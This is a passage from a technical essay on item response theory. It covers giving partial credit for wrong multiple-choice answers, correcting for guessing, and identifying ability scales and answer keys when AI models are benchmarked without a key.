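A partial credit model requires a ranking of the wrong answers. The ranking can come from experts, who read the distractors and judge which reflect some understanding. *Diagnostic Opportunities Using Rasch Measurement* (Wind and Gale, 2015) studies a science test whose distractors target known misconceptions, which gives the writers of such a test a reason to rank one wrong answer above another. Giving credit by that ranking assumes that the answers closer to the truth in content are also the ones abler test-takers choose. The experts also have to know the correct answer, so they can't rank answers to unsolved questions unless they can recognize progress without it.

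A rubric fixes the levels before anyone sees the responses, as with the square-root calculation. Using one requires that markers apply it consistently and, as Quan and Wang point out for the GPCM, that a response at one level has met the requirements of the level below. An answer that reaches 5 by luck after a wrong division does not properly fit any level. Markers can also use a rubric to assign levels to free-form answers from AI models, but if the marker is another AI model, its mistakes enter the data too.

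The order can also come from the slopes of a fitted NRM. This requires no judgment about content, but it assumes that θ measures the intended ability, that higher θ means more of that ability, and that the slopes hold for other test-takers. An analyst with good slopes can also skip the partial credit model and use the slopes directly as credit, as researchers have done for some tests of judgment.

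The main reason to choose the simpler model, then, is that it needs fewer respondents. Smith, Kazmi and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing item response theory models for ranking incorrect response options*, follow a guideline of ten respondents per parameter, or about 20 per response option. By that guideline, the 102 language models that Hofmann and colleagues used would be enough for five options, which is about one question. Hofmann and colleagues still fitted a 2PL to whole benchmarks, so analysts don't treat the guideline as a hard limit, but with so few test-takers, each free slope makes the estimates noticeably less precise.

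### Ranking wrong answers about force and motion

Physics education researchers have tried the slope method on a large scale. The Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation (FMCE) is a 47-question multiple-choice test of Newtonian mechanics whose wrong options often match everyday intuitions about motion. *Quantitatively ranking incorrect responses to multiple-choice questions using item response theory* analyzes 12,388 usable sets of FMCE answers from 7,288 students, collected before and after instruction. It assumes that students who get most questions right also tend to choose better wrong answers.

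The plain nominal response model (NRM) occasionally produced a reversed scale, so the analysis used a nested model that needs the answer key. In the nested model, a two-parameter logistic (2PL) model gives the probability of the correct option, and an NRM divides the remaining probability among the wrong options. The right-or-wrong marks determine the scale on which the nested model places the wrong options.

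One question describes a toy car that moves left and speeds up at a steady rate, and asks for the graph of the force on it. The correct graph shows a constant force to the left. Among the wrong answers, a constant force to the right ranked highest, with 3% of the responses, followed by no force, with under 1%. A changing force ranked below both, although it was the most popular wrong answer, with 52%. The researchers suspected that teachers would be surprised that "no force" ranked above a changing force. An expert might well have ranked the wrong answers differently.

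On another question, about a car slowing down as it rolls up a ramp, the most popular wrong answer, with 44% of the responses, was a force up the ramp that decreases. Only one option ranked lower. The wrong options above it each got either the direction of the force right or the fact that it is constant, so here the slopes do seem to track partial understanding.

Both rankings ignore how popular an answer is, because they use the slopes and not the intercepts. *Motivations for using the item response theory nominal response model* (Smith and Bendjilali, 2022) gives a mathematical argument for leaving out the intercepts, from the premise that a test's purpose is to estimate what students know. This agrees with the NRM's likelihood equation, where an answer's credit is its slope.

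To judge whether two slopes differed, the researchers refitted the nested model to more than 100,000 random samples of 7,300 answer sets. They called two slopes different if the averages of their distributions were at least 1.3 standard deviations apart, and equal if they were less than 0.5 standard deviations apart. The threshold for a difference is lenient, because a gap of 1.3 standard deviations would be smaller than the standard error of the difference if the errors in the two slopes were independent. Some of the published differences between slopes may therefore be noise.

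In their later study, Smith and colleagues tested the rankings by fitting a plain NRM to the same data without specifying the correct answers. The correct option had the highest slope on every question, and the wrong answers came out in nearly the same order as before. The order changed much more when they used different students, in a second collection of 9,875 answer sets. On 45 of the 47 questions, the most popular wrong answer ranked higher than it had in the first collection, and on seven it moved from last or tied for last among the wrong answers to first.

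The constant force to the right remained the best wrong answer about the accelerating car in all the analyses. Five other questions also had a stable best wrong answer, and in none of the six was it the most popular wrong answer. Rankings from all the tests taken before instruction largely agreed with rankings from all those taken after it. But when Smith and colleagues removed rare options to find an order that held everywhere, 22 questions were left with only the correct option and one wrong one. They had no complete explanation for the instability, but they suspect that rare options cause much of it, because a few students can shift the slope of an option that hardly anyone chooses.

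The question about the accelerating car also shows that the two standards for partial credit can give opposite results. In 2011 Andrich and Irene Styles applied the Rasch approach to distractors, arguing that a distractor that carries information about ability deserves partial credit and shouldn't be pooled with the other wrong answers. But the constant force to the right fails Andrich's requirement for the thresholds. Placing it between the correct answer, with 27% of the responses, and all the other wrong answers, with 67%, gives rough thresholds of ln(67/3) = 3.1 and ln(3/27) = −2.2. These are reversed because only 3% of students chose the option. Its slope still makes it the best wrong answer in both collections, which is the better reason for giving it credit.

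A ranking of answers does not determine how much credit each should get. On this question, the nested model's slopes were 2.31 for the constant force to the right, 0.76 for no force and −0.16 for the most popular wrong answer. If credit rose in equal steps, the gap of 1.55 between the first two answers would count the same as the gap of 0.92 between the last two. Smith and colleagues leave the question of how to convert ranks into credit to later work.

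### Credit when one answer has several reasons

The models so far treat everyone who gives the same response alike, although one student may choose the Sun from knowledge and another by guessing. *Microstate Response Model* (Lee and Jo, 2026) allows for this by giving each option one or more hidden reasons, called microstates, each with its own slope and intercept. The probability of an option is the sum of the exponentials for its reasons, divided by the sum for all the item's reasons. With one reason per option, the model is the NRM. On an item marked right or wrong, a second reason for the correct answer, with the same slope as the wrong answer, represents guessing. The chance of success then no longer falls to zero among the weakest test-takers.

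For partial credit, the analyst assigns points to each option, and the model gives the expected points at each ability. The GPCM is the special case with one reason per level and points of 0, 1, 2 and so on. Lee and Jo also prove that a test is one large item in their model. A two-question test has four results (both right, only the first right, only the second right, or neither). If each question is worth a point, the two results with one right answer merge into a single level of credit. When the questions differ in discrimination, the merged level is a sum of exponentials with different slopes. An NRM can't represent that sum, but their model can, so partial credit on an item and the total score on a test become the same kind of quantity.

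Lee and Jo report that their model had the best overall balance of fit, simplicity and prediction on data from PISA 2015, an international school assessment. However, the analyst must choose the number of reasons for each item, and the responses only partly identify each reason. The model also lets the chance of a right answer fall as ability rises over part of the scale, so Lee and Jo instead require that greater ability always make a perfect score more likely and a score of zero less likely. They warn that without this requirement, such a model can easily recover ability in the wrong direction. The analyst must know which answers are correct to impose it.

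## How much of the extra information holds up in human tests?

On Bock's vocabulary test, the nominal response model (NRM) appeared to measure people of below-median ability much more precisely than right-or-wrong marking did. But Bock calculated that precision from a fitted model that doesn't account for guessing.

Test-makers who mark answers right or wrong often allow for guessing with the three-parameter logistic model (3PL), which adds a lower limit $g$ to the 2PL:

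$$P(\theta) = g + \frac{1-g}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

With $g = 0.25$, the chance rate for four options, even the weakest test-takers answer correctly a quarter of the time. A correct answer from one of them is probably luck, so it is weak evidence of ability.

### Guessing and overstated information

Early studies suggested that the NRM could reach the same precision with fewer multiple-choice items. To find out why, García-Pérez (2014), in *Multiple-Choice Tests*, fitted three models to a real test: the NRM, the 3PL, and a model that uses the chosen option, as the NRM does, and allows for guessing. The two models that use the chosen option gave higher information curves than the 3PL, but on closer inspection the advantage looked like an artifact, and two simulation studies confirmed this. He concluded that the NRM's structure is inadequate for multiple-choice items.

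A hypothetical item shows how such an artifact can arise. Suppose the item follows the 3PL with $a = 1.5$, $b = 0$ and $g = 0.25$, and everyone who errs picks one of three distractors at random, so the choice of distractor carries no information. If abilities follow a standard normal distribution, the closest-fitting NRM gives the three distractors equal slopes, and its curve for the correct option is a 2PL with discrimination about 1.02 and difficulty about −0.59.

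| θ | Answers right, true | Answers right, NRM | Information, true | Information, NRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 29% | 19% | 0.013 | 0.16 |
| −1 | 39% | 40% | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 63% | 65% | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 86% | 84% | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 96% | 93% | 0.08 | 0.06 |

At θ = −2, the information calculated from the NRM is about twelve times too high. An adaptive test that stops once the calculated standard error is small enough would stop far too early for weak test-takers. Bock and later researchers also found their gains in this inflated region, so a higher information curve there isn't enough to show that the distractors are informative.

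The NRM could still seem to fit this item well. At θ = −1 its curve is only one percentage point from the truth, but its information is twice the true value, because information depends on how steeply the curve rises. This may reconcile García-Pérez's criticism with *Fitting polytomous item response theory models to multiple-choice tests* (Drasgow, Levine and colleagues, 1995), which found that Bock's model fitted surprisingly well and that adding parameters brought no improvement.

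García-Pérez found one condition under which distractors help. The model that allows for guessing outperformed the 3PL when the popularity of distractors rose over part of the ability scale and fell over another. He adds that real tests rarely show this pattern.

The condition makes sense if weak test-takers guess. Near the bottom of the scale, about 75% of answers to a four-option item are then wrong, and this share hardly changes with ability. One distractor can therefore become less popular there only if another becomes more popular. If none ever does, the mix of wrong answers stays the same, and the choice of distractor adds no information about ability among the weakest test-takers, where the NRM was expected to add the most. It can still add information higher up the scale, where the total share of wrong answers falls and the distractors may lose popularity at different rates.

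### Two models that allow for guessing

The third model in García-Pérez's comparison was the multiple-choice model that Thissen and Steinberg proposed in 1984. It adds a hidden "don't know" category to the NRM, with its own slope $a_0$ and intercept $c_0$, and shares out that category's members among the visible options:

$$P_k(\theta) = \frac{e^{a_k\theta + c_k} + d_k\,e^{a_0\theta + c_0}}{\sum_{h=0}^{m} e^{a_h\theta + c_h}}$$

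Here $d_k$ is the proportion of people in the hidden category who choose option $k$, and these proportions add up to 1. Samejima's model also has a hidden category but fixes every $d_k$ at $1/m$. Letting the proportions vary allows for people who guess C more often than A. If the hidden category has the lowest slope, the weakest test-takers nearly all belong to it, so their chance of success levels off at the correct option's $d_k$ instead of falling to zero. With varying proportions, a four-option item has 11 free parameters, compared with six in the NRM.

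Suh and Bolt (2010), in *Nested Logit Models for Multiple-Choice Item Response Data*, start from a different account of how people answer. Test-takers first try to solve the problem, and they consider the options only afterward. In the resulting nested logit model, which the physics researchers used to rank wrong answers about force and motion, the probability of choosing distractor $k$ is

$$P_k(\theta) = \bigl(1 - P(\theta)\bigr)\,\frac{e^{\lambda_k\theta + \xi_k}}{\sum_{h} e^{\lambda_h\theta + \xi_h}}$$

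where $P(\theta)$ is a 2PL or 3PL curve for the correct option, $\lambda_k$ and $\xi_k$ are the distractor's slope and intercept, and the sum runs over the distractors only. With four options the 2PL version has six parameters, as many as the NRM, and a guessing limit adds a seventh.

This structure fixes a second weakness of the NRM. Merging an NRM's distractors into a single "wrong" category generally changes the form of the curve for the correct option. In a nested model, merging them leaves exactly the 2PL or 3PL that the analyst started with. Suh and Bolt point out that analysts can therefore decide item by item whether to use the distractors.

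It also allows a fairer test of how much information the distractors add. The NRM differs from the 3PL in its curve for the correct option as well as in its use of the distractors, so a difference in results could come from either. Haberman, Liu and Lee (2019), in *Distractor Analysis for Multiple-Choice Tests*, a research report from the testing organization ETS, avoid this problem by comparing three models on a high-stakes international test for non-native speakers of a language: the NRM, a nested model, and a version of the nested model in which the choice of distractor is unrelated to proficiency once the answer is wrong. The last two have the same form of curve for right answers, so any improvement of one over the other must come from the distractors. They judge the models by their fit, the reliability of the scores and the scores themselves.

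Some evidence supports Suh and Bolt's account of how people answer. *How Much g Is in the Distractor?* (Forthmann, Förster and colleagues, 2020) reviews studies of puzzles in which the test-taker completes a pattern of figures. People who work out the answer before turning to the options tend to have higher ability, and those who spend more of their time eliminating options tend to do worse. However, a nested model's good fit doesn't prove that people work in two steps, because the model could also describe the choices of people who go back and forth between the puzzle and the options.

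Unlike the NRM and the multiple-choice model, the nested model requires the analyst to specify the correct option, which is a serious drawback when there is no gold label.

### When a correct answer lowers the estimate

Partial credit for wrong answers can have the absurd result that a wrong answer earns a higher ability estimate than the correct one. For example, a test might have five items whose options have the same slopes as the Sun item (1, 0.4, −0.4 and −1, with intercepts of zero). The correct option has slope 1 on the first four items, but on the fifth it has slope 0.4 and a distractor has slope 1. If a test-taker gets three of the first four items right and chooses the option with slope −1 on the other, the slopes of the chosen options sum to 2. Answering the fifth item correctly raises the sum to 2.4, which gives an ability estimate of about 0.92, while choosing the distractor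 raises it to 3, which gives an estimate of about 1.25.

*An Item Response Model for Nominal Data* (Revuelta, 2005) applies an existing criterion, rising selection ratios, that rules this out. The odds of choosing the correct option over each distractor must increase with ability. In the NRM, the log of these odds changes at the rate $a_c - a_k$, the correct option's slope minus the distractor's, so the criterion holds only if the correct option has the highest slope. The formula doesn't guarantee this, but it held throughout the force and motion test.

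Revuelta shows that Thissen and Steinberg's model doesn't meet the criterion either. Suppose one wrong option is a popular misconception. People who know nothing guess, so they choose it about as often as the correct option. People who know a little fall for the misconception, so the odds of choosing the correct option over it drop before rising again among abler people. An item can behave like this without being badly written. Revuelta's own model imposes rising selection ratios and uses three parameters for each wrong option.

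Nested models treat the correct option separately, but they don't guarantee the criterion. In the 2PL version, the log-odds of the correct option over distractor $k$ change with ability at the rate $a - (\lambda_k - \bar\lambda)$, where $\bar\lambda$ is the average slope of the distractors, weighted by their popularity at that ability. A distractor can therefore earn more than the correct answer if its slope exceeds the average by more than $a$. This can happen more easily in the 3PL version at low abilities, where correct answers are mostly lucky guesses. Giving more credit there for a distractor that reflects partial understanding might be statistically sensible, but it would be hard to justify to an examinee who had answered correctly.

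A distractor with a higher slope than the keyed option can also mean that the answer key is wrong, so whether to force the model to give the keyed option the highest slope depends on how much the analyst trusts the key.

Distractors can meet this criterion without being informative. Forthmann and colleagues simulated two items with nearly identical curves for the correct option. The distractors had equal slopes on one item and widely different slopes on the other. The usual statistic for checking rising selection ratios didn't distinguish the items, because it had its maximum value of 1 for every distractor on both. The correlation between choosing a distractor and the test score didn't distinguish them either, because it compares people who chose the distractor with everyone else, including those who answered correctly. Detecting informative distractors requires comparing people who chose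 different wrong answers.

### Distractors that measure a different ability

The models so far assume that a single trait governs both whether a test-taker answers correctly and which distractor they choose when they don't. Bolt, Wollack and Suh question this assumption in *Application of a Multidimensional Nested Logit Model to Multiple-Choice Test Items* (2012). One of their sample items asks for the greatest common divisor of 20 and 36, with the options 180, 108, 56, 4 (correct) and 2. The least common multiple is 180, so a student who chose it may have calculated correctly and confused the two terms. A student who chose 2 found a common divisor but stopped too soon. If confusion over terms depends more on language than on arithmetic, the choice between these distractors would partly measure language.

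Bolt and colleagues extended the nested model so that one trait determines success and another determines the choice among distractors. The analyst can then estimate how closely the two traits are related. When they differ, the distractors can still provide indirect evidence about the first trait. Bolt and colleagues developed the approach for a university testing center that had to decide whether to use distractors in scoring its multiple-choice tests.

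The value of the indirect evidence depends on the correlation between the two traits. If both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and have a correlation of $\rho$, a choice of distractor carries at most $\rho^2$ times as much information about the first trait, which governs success, as it carries on average about the second. With a correlation of 0.5, at least three quarters of the information is lost. An ordinary nested model would count all of it as information about the first trait, making the scores look more precise than they are.

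### How many test-takers the slopes require

Only people who answer an item incorrectly provide information about how its distractors differ. If two distractors are equally popular and ability among the people who chose them has a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference between their slopes is roughly $2/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of people who chose either one. With 1,000 test-takers and 90% accuracy, about 100 people err, and if their errors are split evenly between two distractors, the standard error is 0.2. With 100 test-takers, only about ten err, and the standard error is about 0.63. In the Sun item, the slopes of Saturn and the Earth differ by 0.8, which would be hard to distinguish from zero with only 100 test-takers.

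Forthmann and colleagues consider samples of about 200 too small for fitting nested models directly. For pilot studies of that size, they suggest a simpler check, which is to calculate the canonical correlation between test performance and choice of distractor among people who answered the item incorrectly. This gives a single number for the whole set of distractors. In simulations designed for samples such as 100 or 200 people, it detected informative distractors more often than Cohen's ω, a measure of how strongly choice of distractor varies between ability groups. A threshold of 0.30 worked better than 0.10 or 0.50. They also recommend first checking that at least 5% of people choose each distractor, which is only ten people in a sample of 200.

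Estimating people's abilities takes less data than estimating each slope, because errors in many slopes partly cancel out. Tour, Mengcheng and Tao (2017, *An investigation of enhancement of ability evaluation*) simulated four-option tests with 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 respondents. A 20-item test requires 120 item parameters in the nested model, against 40 in the 2PL. Even so, when the simulated answers followed an NRM, the average error of the NRM's ability estimates on 20 items was about the same with 1,000 respondents (0.237) as with 4,000 (0.231). The simulations didn't include smaller samples.

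### Measured gains

The most direct human evidence comes from *Same Test, Better Scores* (2019), which analyzed nearly 3,000 job applicants' answers to a 20-item online test of logical reasoning. It measures precision by reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than measurement error. The last column below converts each gain into the number of extra items that would raise reliability equally, assuming they were as good as the existing ones. The four-parameter model (4PL) also allows strong test-takers to slip on easy items.

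| Curve for the correct option | Marked right or wrong | With distractors (nested) | Gain | Equivalent extra items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2PL | 0.849 | 0.867 | 0.018 | 3 |
| 3PL | 0.868 | 0.887 | 0.019 | 4 |
| 4PL | 0.873 | 0.888 | 0.015 | 3 |

The gains are modest, though all three confidence intervals exclude zero. Four extra items on a test of 20 correspond to about 20% more information, well below the 101% that Fei and colleagues report for language models. Moving from the 2PL to the 3PL raised reliability by 0.019 without using the distractors, so allowing for guessing raised it as much as recording which wrong answer each applicant chose.

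The plain NRM had a reliability of 0.857, above the 2PL but below the 3PL, and its fit was only borderline acceptable. An analyst with an answer key would have done better to use the 3PL, which scores answers as right or wrong and allows for guessing. The 3PL can't be used without a key, so 0.857 looks respectable for an analyst who doesn't have one. But the reliability figures rely on standard errors from the fitted models, and the NRM doesn't allow for guessing, so its figure may be too high for the reason García-Pérez gives.

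Greater reliability may not lead to better hiring. *Same Test, Better Scores* has no data on job performance, so it couldn't test whether the new scores predict it better than the old ones. The gain in reliability was also largest among applicants of low ability, while recruiters usually want to distinguish between the strongest. According to the curves for one sample item, applicants with an ability of about −2.7 tend to choose one distractor, and those below −3 tend to choose another. If ability is normally distributed, only about ten of the applicants would be below −2.7. The relative popularity of the two distractors also changes higher up the scale, but strong applicants rarely choose either.

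Some older studies found no benefit. As Tour and colleagues recount, Sigel found in 1963 that people's patterns of error were unrelated to their scores. Jacobs and Vandeventer found a relationship in 1970 but could not use it to improve estimates of ability. Both studies used total scores, which are less precise than a model of each item.

The simulations by Tour and colleagues suggest that the benefit depends on the length of the test. This table gives the average absolute error in ability with 4,000 respondents when the simulated answers followed an NRM:

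| Items | NRM | Nested model | 2PL, right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.313 | 0.317 | 0.386 |
| 20 | 0.231 | 0.246 | 0.297 |
| 30 | 0.195 | 0.230 | 0.254 |
| 40 | 0.173 | 0.227 | 0.227 |
| 50 | 0.163 | 0.239 | 0.211 |

On 10 or 20 items, the nested model was clearly more accurate than right-or-wrong marking, but its advantage had disappeared by 40 items, and on 50 it did worse. A mismatch between the nested model and answers generated by an NRM seems a more likely cause of the rise in error on long tests than the one Tour and colleagues give, which is too few respondents for so many parameters. Increasing the number of respondents from 1,000 to 4,000 only reduced the nested model's error on 50 items from 0.244 to 0.239, while the NRM, which has as many parameters, kept improving. When the answers came from a generalized partial credit model instead, the nested model remained more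 accurate than right-or-wrong marking on 50 items, with an error of 0.239 against 0.307.

These simulations favor using distractors because they include no guessing and draw the NRM's slopes from the whole range between −2 and 2, which makes many distractors differ sharply. Tour and colleagues also tested real answers from 1,035 first-graders to a 32-item Chinese vocabulary test. They removed items at random to make shorter tests and checked how closely the results matched the ability estimates from the full test. Using the distractors improved accuracy here too. Since the full test contained all the items in each shorter one, this shows that the scores became more consistent, but not that they measured vocabulary better.

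In the simulations, tests with four, five and six options gave similar accuracy. The kinds of errors the distractors represent probably matter more than the number of distractors. Forthmann and colleagues cite a study of children's pattern puzzles in which the most informative errors were options that shared features with the solution or repeated a neighboring part of the pattern. They recommend generating distractors by rule, so that each one reflects a known kind of mistake. The evidence from human tests therefore favors using distractor choices in scoring when the test is short, the distractors are deliberately designed, many test-takers find the items hard, and at least 1,000 people have answered them. It also favors the nested model, which needs an answer key.

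## What can be identified when no answer key is supplied?

Unlike nested models, the plain nominal response model (NRM) doesn't need an answer key. An analyst can calculate its likelihood from just a table showing which option each test-taker chose. *Evaluation of Different Scoring Rules for a Noncognitive Test in Development* (Guo, Zu and colleagues, 2016) therefore suggests the NRM for tests whose keys are missing or doubtful.

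An analyst can always fit these models without an answer key, but how much the fit can establish depends on identifiability. If two sets of parameter values predict the same data, collecting more answers won't help to choose between them.

### Shifts, units and reversals

Some ambiguities in the NRM are harmless. An item's response probabilities depend only on the differences between its slopes and between its intercepts, so requiring each set to sum to zero removes the ambiguity without changing the probabilities.

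The ability scale has no natural zero or unit either. For any numbers $m$ and $s$ (with $s$ not zero), an analyst can replace each ability θ by $(\theta - m)/s$, each slope $a$ by $sa$ and each intercept $c$ by $c + am$. The exponents stay the same:

$$sa\cdot\frac{\theta - m}{s} + c + am = a\theta + c$$

Noventa, Ye and colleagues, in *On the Identifiability of 3- and 4-Parameter Item Response Theory Models*, call shifts and changes of unit in the ability scale local ambiguities, because they give infinitely many equivalent solutions arbitrarily close to one another. Fixing the mean of the abilities at 0 and their standard deviation at 1 picks out one of these solutions.

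Requiring the abilities to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 still leaves one alternative solution. Setting $m = 0$ and $s = -1$ reverses the sign of every ability and every slope without changing that mean or standard deviation. This ambiguity is global because the reversed solution is far from the original.

When answers are marked right or wrong, a reversed ability scale is easy to rule out. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, fit a 2PL model and require every slope to be positive, so higher ability always raises the chance of a correct answer. Without a key, an analyst doesn't know which option's slope should be high.

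Suppose models T and U answer the Sun item and a second invented item, "Which planet has the shortest year?" The correct answers are the Sun and Mercury. In fit 1, T has an ability of 1 and U has an ability of −1. Fit 2 swaps these values.

| Option | Intercept | Slope, fit 1 | Slope, fit 2 | T chooses it | U chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 0 | 1 | −1 | 52% | 7% |
| Saturn | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 28% | 13% |
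| Earth | 0 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 13% | 28% |
| Moon | 0 | −1 | 1 | 7% | 52% |
| Mercury | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 58% | 18% |
| Venus | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 26% | 27% |
| Mars | 0 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 12% | 33% |
| Neptune | −0.8 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 4% | 22% |

The last two columns are the same for both fits. For example, the exponent for T choosing Mercury is 0.8 × 1 + 0.5 = 1.3 in fit 1 and −0.8 × −1 + 0.5 = 1.3 in fit 2. But the fits lead to opposite conclusions. In fit 1, T is more able, and the Sun and Mercury have the highest slopes. In fit 2, U is more able, and the Moon and Neptune have the highest slopes.

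The reversal has to apply to all the items at once. If only the second item's slopes changed sign, T's chance of choosing Mercury would fall from 58% to 18%, and enough data would rule that out. A test of 100 four-option questions has about $10^{60}$ possible keys. If the correct option always has the highest slope on a properly oriented scale, a perfect key-free fit reduces these to two, and one reliable fact from outside can decide between them. (This assumes that the same models answered all the items. If one group answered half the benchmark and another group the other half, each half could reverse separately.)

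The software's starting values determine which of the two solutions appears. Bee and colleagues warn in *A General Theorem and Proof for the Identification of Composed CFA Models* that repeatedly fitting an unidentified model to the same data can lead to different conclusions. Here, two runs could rank the AI models in opposite orders.

A standard normal prior on ability, which Fei and colleagues use, doesn't determine the direction of the ability scale because it is symmetric around zero. A full Bayesian analysis with this prior and no other information about direction would give the two solutions equal weight, so every model's posterior mean ability would be zero. An asymmetric prior would favor one solution, but only by assuming, for example, that very weak models are more common than very strong ones.

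### How an anchor fixes the direction, and how it fails

An anchor item is one with a verified answer. If an astronomer confirms that the Sun is correct, the analyst keeps fit 1, where more capable models tend to choose the Sun. Knowing which of two models is more capable works just as well. If U is a much weaker predecessor of T, fit 2 must be the reversed one. The safest pair is two models far apart in ability, which is easy to find in Fei and colleagues' collection because its models range from 70 million to 235 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

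An analyst with neither kind of fact might assume that popular answers are usually right, and choose the direction in which those answers tend to have high slopes. This relies less on popularity than a majority vote, which goes wrong on every item where the majority is wrong. Choosing the right direction only requires the majority to be right on balance, though this may not hold for very hard questions.

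A wrong anchor does far more damage than a wrong key on an ordinary test, where it spoils one item. If the direction depends on a single anchor and the anchor is wrong, the whole ranking is upside down. This can happen in several ways:

- The verified answer may not be correct after all.
- The answer may be correct, but abler models may avoid it because they fall for a trap that weaker models miss.
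- The estimate may be too noisy. If the models that choose the correct answer are truly 0.4 higher in average ability than the rest, and the standard error of that difference is 0.6, the estimated difference will be negative about a quarter of the time.

Using several anchors reduces the risk. If each one independently has an 80% chance of pointing in the right direction, the majority of five is right 94% of the time, and the majority of eleven 99%. Anchors that fail for the same reason, such as a mistake that the strong models share, give less protection.

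An anchor item's verified answer can also fail to have the highest slope in either fit. If Saturn were the verified answer to the Sun item, its slope would rank second in fit 1 and third in fit 2. The analyst could still use the anchor to choose a direction, but would also know that the option with the highest slope isn't always correct.

### Partial credit models fix the direction in advance

In a partial credit model, the direction of the ability scale comes from the order that somebody gave the responses before the fit. The partial credit model (PCM) fixes the slopes at 0, 1, 2 and so on, which determines the unit of ability as well as the direction, so analysts estimate the spread of ability instead of setting it to 1. Only the zero point remains arbitrary, because adding a constant to every ability and every threshold leaves the response probabilities unchanged. The generalized partial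 credit model (GPCM) leaves the unit free and requires the discrimination $a$ to be positive. Otherwise, changing the signs of $a$, θ and the thresholds together would leave $a(\theta - \delta_r)$ unchanged.

Because the direction comes from the scoring, the data can't show that someone scored the whole test backward. If an analyst reverses the levels on every item, so that the best response gets level 0 and the worst gets the top level, the PCM will fit exactly as well as before, but with every ability reversed. If the analyst reverses only a few items, the fit suffers, because test-takers who do well elsewhere seem to do badly on those items. Good fit is therefore evidence that the items are scored consistently, but not that higher scores mean better responses.

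A worked example by de Ayala (2009), *Application of the NR Model to a Science Test, MMLE, MULTILOG*, applies the NRM to 1,799 Canadian students' responses to four physical science questions from a 1995 international survey. Three were multiple-choice questions with four options, and the fourth was an open-ended question scored on a four-level rubric. The NRM treated the rubric's levels as unordered, but their slopes still came out in the right order (−0.73, −0.18, −0.10 and 0.66).

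The correct response had the highest slope on all four questions. On the open-ended one, a vote would have failed because more students gave a partly correct response (551) than a correct one (453). The slopes rose in unequal steps, and requiring equal steps made the fit significantly worse. The example is encouraging for key-free scoring, but it covers only four questions, and the mirror-image fit would have given the worst response to each question the highest slope.

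### How many models the estimates need

An item with $K$ options has $K$ slopes and $K$ intercepts. Each set must sum to zero, which leaves $2(K-1)$ free parameters, or six for four options and 18 for ten. De Ayala's four questions therefore need 24 parameters. They have 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible response patterns, which gives 255 free proportions. A model with more free parameters than free proportions can't be identifiable. For example, a 2PL for two items with a standard normal ability distribution has four parameters but only three free proportions. De Ayala's questions have more than enough proportions, but that doesn't guarantee identifiability.

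Even an identifiable model may give estimates too weak to use, because identifiability assumes that the response probabilities are known exactly. Noventa and colleagues give the example of the three-parameter logistic (3PL) model. If abilities are treated as fixed numbers, four people of different ability and two items of different discrimination are enough to identify the model, apart from the origin and unit of the ability scale. With real answers, the probabilities have to be estimated, and a change in the guessing parameter can almost cancel a change in the slope, so the likelihood is nearly flat and the estimates are unstable.

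A key-free NRM has the same practical problem when few AI models take the test, because each model chooses only one option per item. The last two columns of this table concern the gap of 0.6 between the slopes of the options "the Sun" and "Saturn". Their values hold if abilities follow a standard normal distribution and are known exactly, and if the analyst compares only the models that chose one of those two options.

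| Models | Answers per parameter, four options | Answers per parameter, ten options | Standard error of the slope gap | Chance that Saturn's slope comes out higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 0.82 | 23% |
| 50 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.52 | 12% |
| 200 | 33 | 11 | 0.26 | 1% |

These standard errors roughly match those from real data. For 1,799 test-takers, the same calculation gives 0.09, and the slope differences for de Ayala's first question have standard errors of 0.09 to 0.12.

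With 50 models, an analyst who knew the direction of the scale and took the option with the highest slope as the correct answer would still pick Saturn over the Sun about one time in eight. With 20 models, an option that 5% of models choose has a 36% chance of not being chosen at all. De Ayala points out that the parameters of an unchosen option can't be estimated from the data, and recommends refitting the item with fewer options.

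Adding more questions doesn't solve this problem. *Sample Size and the Recovery of Nominal Response Model Item Parameters* varied the number of items separately and found that it had little effect on how well the item parameters could be estimated, although earlier work had suggested that the ratio of test-takers to total item parameters was decisive. The guideline of ten respondents per parameter therefore seems more sensible for each item than for a whole test. An item would then require 60 models if it has four options and 180 if it has ten, which is demanding but not hopeless.

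Takayama and Shimizu simulated 2PL tests with 25 to 1,000 respondents. Errors in the item parameters shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the number of respondents, so halving them takes four times as many respondents. Errors in the ability estimates shrank in the same way with the number of items. A benchmark with 50 models as respondents and 10,000 questions as items might therefore rank the models well enough for a leaderboard but identify the correct answers to individual questions poorly.

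As Takayama and Shimizu note, asking the same model repeatedly doesn't add respondents, although it can reduce noise. The probability a model gives to an option is more informative than a single choice. In their simulations, adding 50 models with recorded probabilities to 100 models marked right or wrong reduced the errors in the item parameters slightly more than adding another 100 marked models. This result depends on their assumption that the probabilities vary less than single answers, and their method still requires the answer key to determine which option's probability to record.

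### Sharing parameters between options

Analysts can also reduce the number of parameters by building slopes from features that many options share. For example, on a physics test, every distractor that gets the direction of a force right could receive the same addition to its slope. Analysts then have to choose features whose effects they can tell apart.

Suppose an analyst gives the options of the Sun item one value for being a star, another for being a planet and a third for being a moon. Each option belongs to exactly one of these groups, so adding 5 to all three values adds 5 to every slope and changes no probability. The data therefore identify only the differences between the values. In general, in a table with one row per option and one column per feature, the feature values are identified only if no column is a weighted sum of the other columns and a column of ones. *Equivalent MIRID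 Models* (2003) uses a similar condition for a related family of models, whose parameters are identifiable only if the table of features has full column rank, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others.

Two different sets of features can also lead to exactly the same predictions. If an analyst replaced the star and moon columns with their sum and difference, the model could still produce every set of slopes it could before. The fit therefore can't show which set of features correctly explains the test-takers' errors. Sharing parameters doesn't fix the direction of the scale either, because changing the sign of every feature's value reverses all the slopes.

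### Three informative items are enough in theory

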